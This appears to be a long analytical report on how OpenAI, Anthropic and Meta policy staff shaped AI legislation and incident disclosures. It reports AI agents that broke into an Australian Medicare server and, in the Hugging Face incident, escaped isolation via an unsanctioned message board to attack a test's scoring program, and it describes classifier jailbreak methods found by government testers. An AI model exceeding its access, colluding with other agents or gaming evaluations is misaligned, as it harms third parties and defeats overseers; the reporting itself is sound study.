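On this evidence, OpenAI's policy staff didn't answer a technical question in its testers' place, because the company took no position on one. But they didn't help the testers' views reach legislators either. OpenAI had been running tests of this kind for years, yet it didn't say in its formal letter whether the duties in the bill would work. The company may have said more in private, since Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions.

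Two former employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, answered the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. The dispute therefore wasn't simply between technical and policy staff.

They argued that the federal proposals OpenAI cited wouldn't protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. They said most of the bill's duties matched promises OpenAI had already made voluntarily to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, but they doubted that voluntary promises were enough. They also accused the company of violating its own safety procedures when it deployed GPT-4 in India. OpenAI called their account of its position a "mischaracterization",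 according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had a good answer to the warning that companies would leave California. The bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so moving headquarters wouldn't have avoided it. Wiener made the same point and called the warning a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024). This point doesn't fully answer OpenAI's letter, which quoted a congresswoman's fear that companies might also "simply not release models in California". A company could have escaped the law that way, but only by giving up a very large market.

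### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic instead said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, set out this position in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic accepted that catastrophic risks were likely in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. Its main objection was to the state enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred.

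The objection drew on Anthropic's technical experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Dempsey argued that if a company couldn't get its own safety plan right at the first attempt, a new state agency could easily require the wrong things. He proposed that companies write their own plans, that the state punish them for lying about those plans, and that companies share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

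The case for liability also rested on a technical premise. Dempsey wrote that developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, so they have a duty to investigate how the model might cause a catastrophe and to take reasonable steps to prevent one. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product this way, so courts don't hold it responsible.

The final bill met some of Anthropic's requests and not others.

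| What Anthropic asked for | Its reason | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best | Kept large fines for actual harm or imminent danger, but let the attorney general seek a court order earlier |
| No new Frontier Model Division | The agency would lack experience of building such models | Dropped the division, but created a board and gave another agency power over audits |
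| Courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan | This would reward plans that worked | Made quality a relevant factor |
| 15 days to report an incident | A short deadline would distract the people responding | Kept 72 hours |
| Less exact descriptions of tests | Methods change during months of training | Required enough detail to repeat a test, where reasonably possible |
| No checks on customers of large computing clusters | Federal rules already covered this | Kept the checks |
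| No whistleblower rules for contractors | The rules might reach even food vendors | Covered contractors who assess or manage critical risks |

Anthropic had more influence over the design of enforcement than over day-to-day details. It based its request for a longer reporting deadline directly on its experience of running models, but legislators rejected the request.

On 21 August, the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "substantially improved" and thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei also wrote that the company's work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. He made the uncertainty of this technical finding clear to the governor, but gave no test results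 for Newsom's staff to examine.

Anthropic used the immaturity of safety science mainly to argue for lighter duties. It could also support stricter oversight, because a company that can't yet tell which precautions work may misjudge whether its model is safe. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's conduct to OpenAI's but disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

### Disagreement about risk and disagreement about government

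OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposing conclusions in these letters, but both supported the bill's safety aims and saw a case for handling national security federally. Amodei wrote that a federal approach might be best in theory, but that Congress would probably not act in time. They differed mainly over whether California should wait, which depended on a political forecast that a policy department is better qualified to make than a team of testers.

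The forecast has held up so far. Two years later, both companies were still asking for binding federal rules.

A company can avoid debating whether AI should be regulated by arguing about which government should do it. Supporting a federal law commits a company to little if Congress is unlikely to pass one. A useful check is therefore whether the company backs binding duties at the level of government it prefers. The three federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would have given congressional backing to a safety institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or withhold one. The argument for federal rules still had some substance, because a company that operates nationally does face real costs if fifty states write different rules.

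The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also opposed the bill, telling Wiener that it wouldn't achieve its goals and would hinder innovation. Google and Meta raised concerns too, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

Independent researchers were on both sides of the wider debate, but some of the best known supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that technology experts hadn't informed the bill, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

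### The employees' letter and the veto

A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI's opposition surprised some of its longtime staff, who thought the bill was fairly light. In early September, a group of them signed an open letter to Newsom supporting the bill. The bill's sponsors said more than 120 employees of frontier companies supported it.

Kwon sent OpenAI's staff a note encouraging them to sign the letter if they wanted to. The note protected employees who might otherwise have expected trouble for publicly contradicting the company on a bill. But it didn't change the company's position, and Newsom had to weigh a formal letter from OpenAI against the personal views of some of its staff. No public record shows whether OpenAI had asked those staff for their views before it wrote to Wiener.

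On 17 September Newsom signalled some discomfort with the bill but said he hadn't decided, according to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024). He vetoed it on 29 September. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the governor's message contradicted itself by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, so his side's summary should be read with that in mind, but he also acknowledged that Newsom thought the risks were real and that California had a role in dealing with them.

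If Wiener read the message correctly, Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, without accepting the company's main argument. It is impossible to say how much OpenAI's letter mattered, because eight members of Congress had also urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it too.

### OpenAI's positions after the veto

California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on transparency and didn't prescribe standards for companies' safety plans. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the bill was narrower than its predecessor and would carry out the recommendations a working group had reported that June.

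In a letter on California's approach that August, OpenAI (2025) suggested that the state ensure companies "adhere to global and federal safety ecosystems", and said this would create a model for other states. OpenAI had previously argued simply that California should leave frontier models to Washington. The new proposal would give the state a role but leave most of the rules' content to others.

OpenAI also sought a federal law that would override state ones. This preemption was among its priorities for the Trump administration in March 2025, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Chris Lehane by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. When Congress didn't pass preemption, Lehane promoted "reverse federalism", his term for getting similar laws passed in the largest states so that they would work as a national standard. The watchdog says OpenAI's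 input helped weaken major bills in New York and California, but the profile doesn't identify the clauses that changed.

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that Revolving Door Project says copies the language of the other two. Illinois passed SB 315 that year, which Senator Scott Wiener's office says is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. These are probably the same law. If so, OpenAI accepted a kind of state requirement that was in the bill it had opposed in 2024.

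OpenAI was less accommodating about chatbots, at least according to State Senator Steve Padilla. He accused the company of using a ballot initiative to write SB 243, his law protecting children from chatbots, into California's constitution, where later legislators could hardly strengthen it. His office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections* calls the plan an attempt to hijack the law. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a constitutional rule would limit what later legislators could do.

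OpenAI began to speak more favourably about international regulation earlier in 2026. Asked in February whether the company endorsed global rules, Lehane answered, "Yes, we are", according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. Hours earlier, Sam Altman had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which conducts inspections and sets binding standards. Lehane described a much looser system, in which national safety institutes would test models and gradually agree on shared standards. His long-term example was aviation, where other countries had copied the American regulator. An official who heard only Altman could have expected inspectors rather than the advisory bodies Lehane described.

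In June, the same month OpenAI published its views on AI policy and political advocacy, Lehane attended a meeting of heads of state and company chiefs at the G7 summit. He said afterwards that countries and companies were coming together around a forum for AI safety standards, and that the United States would need to lead it.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Twelve days later it called for an American-led international coalition to coordinate standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). It still preferred federal regulation, as it had in Kwon's letter. The larger change was from praising voluntary commitments in 2024 to asking for national duties that companies couldn't decline. This was partly a return to an older position, since Altman had proposed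 a licensing regime to the Senate in 2023.

### Money for and against candidates

While OpenAI was endorsing some regulation, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against politicians who wanted more. Brockman and his wife gave the super PAC Leading the Future about a third of its money, by Revolving Door Project's count, and Andreessen Horowitz was another major funder. The super PAC spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. He lost by just over 4,000 votes. By comparison, OpenAI spent almost $3 million on federal lobbying in all of 2025.

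OpenAI said in June that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future and can't see into its operations. The watchdog thinks this contradicts a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because a person can help start a group and have no control over it later. OpenAI has also acknowledged that Lehane advised at the beginning.

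Some of the watchdog's claims are also imprecise. It says setting up the group was one of Lehane's first acts at OpenAI, but by its account the two affiliated super PACs registered in August and October 2025, a year or more after he took over global policy.

The better objection is that legislators may not care whether a political donation comes from a company or from one of its leaders. Suppose a state senator is considering a bill on model testing. OpenAI's staff tell her that the company supports sensible safety laws, but she knows that its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund an $8 million campaign against a colleague who wrote one. She can reasonably treat his donation as better evidence of what the company's leaders want than what the staff told her, even if he gave the money in his own name.

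Anthropic is a political donor too, backing the super PAC chaired by Brad Carson. Its support is easier to attribute than Brockman's private gift because the money comes from the company itself. But Anthropic also has to persuade legislators that its warnings about risk aren't campaign material. Donations on either side are not evidence of whether a test is feasible or a safeguard works.

### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

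By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much stronger regulation than it had supported in 2024. Dempsey's letter had opposed prescriptive enforcement before harm occurred. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to block releases. Anthropic also wanted developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

The proposed rules would apply to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. They would exempt small companies by covering only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

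Anthropic also said that Congress shouldn't preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety. Both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a national law, and this minimum standard is the main difference between Anthropic's position and the one OpenAI took after the veto.

Anthropic said it changed its position because progress had been so fast that transparency alone was no longer enough. Its strongest example was the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The timing also fits Amodei's 2024 prediction that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. But he had expected this once best practices were better established, and in February 2026 Anthropic's biology tests were still inconclusive. So Anthropic, which had told California that the science was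 too young for strict rules, was now making a different argument, that the danger was too close to wait for the science to mature. That argument could well be right.

### What changed OpenAI's position

OpenAI called for mandatory rules after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The incident gave the company a practical reason to want common rules, though it may not have prompted the call. In early September, Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech cited reports on the incident when they asked companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office.

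But the incident can't explain the whole change, because Lehane endorsed global rules in February and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in May, both before it happened.

Staff pressure may also explain OpenAI's call for mandatory rules. Employees had pressed Lehane about Leading the Future in May, and in July "Pacing the Frontier" added staff pressure over how fast the companies were building. The call came less than three months later. The timing is consistent with staff having influenced the company, but also with executives and staff having reacted separately to the same news.

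A third explanation is political. Three states had passed frontier safety laws, voters had become more hostile to AI, and OpenAI had wanted a single national standard since 2024. A mandatory federal law could create that standard by replacing the state laws, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to support one even if no agent had escaped from a test.

The public record isn't enough to separate these causes. Drafts from before and after July would help, particularly if they showed who added the word "mandatory" and which findings that person had read. If OpenAI kept supporting binding rules after legislators removed preemption from a bill, that would also be informative, because the company would be accepting the duty without the commercial benefit.

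### Research on company evidence and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies use their position to shape rules for their own benefit. The concern is acute for AI because the companies produce much of the technical knowledge that regulators need. In one form, called information capture, companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match or officials can easily assess.

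Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 American federal dockets (official files on proposed rules or requests for information). They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Then they compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations.

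Businesses cited less than most other commenters. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while comments from government bodies, universities, civil society and trade groups had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone gave little support to the idea of information capture, because businesses weren't flooding agencies with formal evidence.

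The study also found that 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, with an uncertainty range of about 55% to 72%. The paper's table contradicts the claim in its discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often. Businesses cited their own work in 15.6% of cases, and universities in 40.3%.

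These results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular, because the sample includes businesses of every kind. Citation counts are also a poor measure of how much an official can learn from a comment. For example, some of the most useful claims in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which wasn't a federal comment, had no paper to support them, such as those about the ambiguities that emerged at the first launch. An official could learn something from these claims that no university could have supplied, but had no way to check it. The study treats reliance on a company's own experience as a sign of advocacy, and it often is, though for some questions about testing there may be no better evidence.

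*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) used interviews to examine regulatory capture in AI governance. Interviews can reveal private conversations that don't appear in dockets of written comments, but they record what people believe about influence. A suspicious expert may see capture where a company merely made a good argument.

According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 fits this fairly well, because in it Anthropic used the state of the science to argue that companies should decide what went into their own safety plans. OpenAI's letter doesn't fit, since it contained almost no technical argument. In its 2026 proposals, by contrast, Anthropic used findings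 about dangerous capabilities to ask that the government have the power to block Anthropic's own products.

Legislators who give a company what it asks for have not necessarily been captured by it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made this point about regulation in general, and the amendments to SB 1047 illustrate it. A critic who says Anthropic captured the bill would have to show that the changes the company won made Californians less safe. Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of Anthropic's requests but still wanted Newsom to sign the amended bill.

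## Briefing governments about tests and incidents

If a company's model breaks into a government server, officials need to know within hours what it accessed and whether the vulnerability is still open, whereas companies and legislators can argue about a bill for months. The engineers who could tell them work for another organisation, often in another country, and several people usually relay a finding before it reaches a minister.

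### The path of a briefing

Suppose an engineer reading test records notices that the model opened files on a ministry's computer. She tells a security colleague, who judges how serious it is. Lawyers ask what the company would be admitting, and policy staff ask which officials will care. Somebody contacts the ministry, the company writes a fuller account, and eventually an executive answers questions in public.

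This sequence is a reconstruction, and companies may merge or skip steps. The last column of the table shows how much of the sequence is on record for the 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare website, which is unusually well documented.

| Step | What can get lost | What a policy specialist can add | On record in the Medicare case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time, if nobody is looking | A reason to look, such as questions from legislators | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
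| Internal triage | Urgency, if staff consider only the technical damage | A sense of which victims make a small breach serious | Only a date |
| Legal and policy review | Uncertainty and unflattering detail | A clear statement of what the official can do next | Barely |
| First contact | Days, if the message reaches the wrong desk | Knowing whom to call | Yes, from government emails |
| Written account | Caveats, as each reader shortens the text | Wording that survives copying | Yes, in three versions |
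| Questioning | Precision, if the witness didn't do the work | Authority to answer for the company | Yes, at a public hearing |

### Twelve weeks to an inbox

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which restates the company's account.

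An agent running the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a website with figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI found out only in August, while reviewing old tests and training runs because of the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

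OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The government counted 84 because it mixed an American date with an Australian one. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the breach for about the first eight weeks, but its security team knew for at least the last four weeks before the email.

### Who knew and who chose when to speak

The email came from OpenAI's security team. Legal and security staff had drafted it, partly with AI, according to Guardian Australia reporting relayed in Stoian's *Ironia OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, on 1 September, nine days before the email went out. Marles later said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then. These accounts don't name whoever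 decided to wait until September, or show whether anyone in Chris Lehane's global affairs department took part.

When Jason Kwon testified for OpenAI in October, he said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it hadn't called a minister because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported.

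If the second explanation is right, security and legal staff handled a diplomatic problem as though it were a software bug, and policy staff did not silence the engineers. OpenAI had people who could have helped, including a team in Australia that the country's digital intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, contacted on 16 September. Its Washington staff also had recent reason to know how politicians would react, because 29 members of Congress had written to Altman on 10 August demanding the logs of the Hugging Face incident, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*.

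The choice of inbox was less careless than it sounds, because security researchers normally report website vulnerabilities to a dedicated address, and Services Australia had one for tip-offs from the public. But that convention is meant for outsiders who find a vulnerability and don't exploit it, and OpenAI's model had exploited this one and taken files. The email explained this but presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency at first treated it as one.

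### What happened to the message in Canberra

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency began to deal with it almost 36 hours later. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better and said that the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

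A weekend passed before the agency started to check whether the hole was real. On 15 September it confirmed the hole, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Signals Directorate and took the site offline. Gallagher's advisers heard on the 17th and the prime minister's office on the 19th, nine days after the email. So the Australian government also lost time while technical staff verified a finding before telling politicians. When Gallagher's office asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of information security answered that the agency had first focused on confirming and containing the problem.

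The released documents show that Services Australia was talking to OpenAI by 19 September and that a call with the company's security team in San Francisco was set for the 22nd. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, wrongly gave the 22nd as the date of first contact.

The account also changed as people copied it. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It also wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Eight days later, a formal submission to Gallagher stated that there was no evidence that "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data" had been accessed, altered or deleted. The words "or data" made this claim broader than OpenAI's, and they are hard to reconcile with the company's admission that its model had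 read parts of program files.

OpenAI then revised its account. IT-Online reported that at the end of September the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or used "credentials" in a different sense. Either way, its main reason for waiting looks weaker. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Yet after at least four weeks of that, its first message still needed correcting on a point that matters to anyone defending a server.

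On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, in which AI systems act in ways that people did not intend, along with six cases, none of them Australian. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect another organisation go on the company's "Slow Track", where it aims to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". Gallagher's staff read about the six cases and worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Although the government had complained of late disclosure, the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

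The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month. He complained to Altman about how OpenAI had told the government and how long it had taken. According to Albanese, Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

### Kwon before the inquiry

A parliamentary committee on AI wanted to question Altman, but OpenAI offered Kwon instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. A week before the hearing, OpenAI had apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models accessed government websites without authorisation. Kwon repeated the apology in Sydney on 6 October and told the committee that the response "was not good enough".

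He also announced that OpenAI would now tell an affected organisation at once, "even with partial information", and keep it updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm if models use the internet in a way they shouldn't during training. In the Medicare case, prompt notice could have saved four weeks, but shortening the eight weeks before that would have required an alarm.

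Early notices will contain more mistakes. A ministry might take a website offline unnecessarily, or relax because the first message missed something. Those mistakes seem less harmful than leaving a vulnerability open for a month, provided that the company states what it doesn't yet know and someone at the ministry preserves those caveats.

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, and it was reviewing test records back to November 2025. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. Governments depend heavily on such searches, and they can't easily tell whether a company has done one well.

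As a senior executive, Kwon could admit fault, change a procedure and say what laws OpenAI would accept, including a duty to report incidents. He also offered a technical judgement, that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". This matters to officials because if a simple trick worked, many other public websites are probably vulnerable to it. An official would want whoever had read the logs to explain the reasons for that judgement.

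Anthropic divided its testimony by subject at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Jeff Bleich, described as its special envoy, spoke about copyright policy. This division is sensible because someone responsible for safeguards then answers for the search, although the committee still had to take the result on trust.

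### What Australia has established since

The committee sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. It thought the breach showed the need for stronger safeguards, and its recommendations included letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

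A separate internal government review produced 18 recommendations. Albanese accepted them all on 10 November but published neither the report nor its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Ministers called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", though Albanese also described the incident as minor for personal privacy. The public hasn't been told whether the review established who at OpenAI held the message back. The documents released two weeks later show almost hour by hour how the news moved through the Australian government, but they reveal little about OpenAI's deliberations beyond the date in August.

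The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties.

The review recommended that the government explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. A lawyer who expects a regulator to use an early admission against the company has good reason to hold the first message until every fact is settled. With some protection, the same lawyer might let a rough notice go out on the first day. But the review also suggested a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, which could make lawyers more cautious. Much will depend on the reporting deadline, which the government hasn't set.

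OpenAI, for its part, promised a task force with independent Australian members to work on notification and coordination with the government.

### What outside authors changed after Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose that it had been broken into. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to its technical report on the incident. On 26 August OpenAI published that report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published reports.

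METR's account gave officials an independent description of what the agents had done. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers. An official would hesitate to take the company's word on motive, because "our agents tried to cheat on a test" sounds much less alarming than "our agents organised themselves and attacked another company". METR's account supports parts of both descriptions.

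The reports also changed what legislators could ask. On 10 August the members of Congress had to demand logs, but by 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee could describe the mechanism itself. In a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee wrote that OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and that this raised a number of questions. METR's report was only partly responsible for this change, since OpenAI published its own report on the same day and the press covered both. But it gave MPs who doubted OpenAI's account another one to compare it with.

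Outside authors didn't make the process faster. The reports came 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, longer than OpenAI's security team is known to have delayed reporting the Medicare breach. But Hugging Face already knew about its break-in and could protect itself while the researchers worked. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had planned to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, so they received nothing for a month and then five paragraphs. A short notice followed by a long report would have served them better.

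Outside authors are also not fully independent of the company. They need its logs and employees who will explain them, as Tomek Korbak did for METR before OpenAI fired him. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR of the incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. That review will depend heavily on how freely Anthropic's staff can talk.

### Engineers who work directly with government testers

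In all of these briefings, someone at a company described evidence to an official who hadn't seen it. Government testing institutes can produce some of the evidence themselves. The two best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company works with them.

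The voluntary arrangement began with consultations and grew into continuing access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes tested the models' constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous help.

Anthropic gave the testers several versions of a model, ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against each added layer. The testers also got early prototypes of the filters, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the list of requests that the filters should block. They could see the score that the filters gave each attempt, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to working. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

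The government testers found serious problems. They could get a request past the filters entirely by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it. Requests written in cipher also got through, as did harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. One "universal jailbreak", a technique that works on many kinds of forbidden request, led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards rather than only block that technique. The testers also built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it was strong.

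In this channel, a caveat is unlikely to get lost between the laboratory and the government, because the government's own engineer saw the filters fail. If a lobbyist later tells a minister that the filters are excellent, a government employee can explain where they failed.

However, policy and legal staff may affect what information is shared through the channel. Somebody has to negotiate the agreements, and a company that volunteers access can also narrow it. Anthropic doesn't say who negotiated its terms. It is also describing its own partnership, and its examples are all flaws that it fixed or was working on. It doesn't mention any institute advising against a release, so readers can't tell what would happen if one did.

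The channel also has to connect with the rest of government. Australia had an AI Safety Institute when OpenAI's email arrived, but the institute only heard about the Medicare breach nine days later, on the same day as the prime minister's office. An institute that tests the filters on a nearly finished product may not see an experimental model during a training run, which is the kind of model involved in the breach. The British and American testers might have had everything Anthropic describes and still missed the breach.

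### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator would be an outsider who works inside the company for a long period, unlike a visiting tester, who sees only what the company has prepared. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

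It isn't clear whether either company has admitted anyone yet, or whether the evaluators could go to a government without the company's approval. The second question matters more for briefings. An evaluator who reports only to the chief executive is much like an internal safety team. If evaluators must send reports through the policy department, the company edits their second opinion before governments see it. An evaluator who can call a ministry directly would be something new, but the company would want rules to protect trade secrets and users' data, and the dispute over Korbak shows how differently the two sides can interpret such rules.

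The Australian committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reported. This is more definite than the pledges, which leave it to the companies to admit evaluators. Albanese's government hasn't clearly adopted the idea. In November it said it would consider requiring companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify it rapidly of incidents, but Bot Mutiny lists these as two separate obligations, so the evaluators wouldn't necessarily be the ones reporting incidents.

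In the Medicare case, an expert with the right to contact the Australian government might have prevented most of the four-week delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email. To prevent the eight-week delay before the discovery, the expert would have had to read the relevant training-run records, among billions of others, in June, when OpenAI's own staff were not looking for break-ins.

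## When policy staff can block or approve technical decisions: Facebook and Meta

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's staff controlled when a government heard about a technical problem. Policy staff have more influence if engineers need their approval before fixing a problem. A *policy veto* is the power to stop or weaken a technical change, whether it comes from a written rule or from a chief executive who usually sides with the policy department. The longest public record of a policy veto comes from Facebook, now Meta. After the 2016 election, its policy staff repeatedly clashed with its integrity teams, the engineers and data scientists who worked on harmful content.

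### One boss for rules and lobbying

Content-policy staff at Facebook wrote the rules on what people could post, and public-policy staff dealt with governments. Both groups answered to Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. A former employee told Politico that this was "an unhealthy dynamic", according to Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021). By the same account, Twitter separated its policy team from the staff who moderated content, and Google's two teams answered to different executives. Teams with separate bosses still have conflicts, but they must take them to someone senior to both, whereas Kaplan could settle a dispute within his own department.

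Engineers and product managers had long decided what to launch in the news feed, the ranked list of posts that users see. By the end of 2018, Kaplan also had a say in those decisions, as Seetharaman reported in *Facebook’s lonely conservative takes on a power position* (2018).

Significant new ranking changes meant to reduce harm needed approval from engineering managers and from the public-policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Staff called this process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments couldn't agree, they took the competing views to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. But many projects never reached him. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) cites people familiar with the work who said that disapproval from Kaplan's team or the communications department could end a project.

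Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the process, said it arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. The concern is serious because a small change in ranking can affect what millions of people read before an election. But Facebook gave much of the work of checking engineers for political bias to staff who were also responsible for maintaining good relations with politicians.

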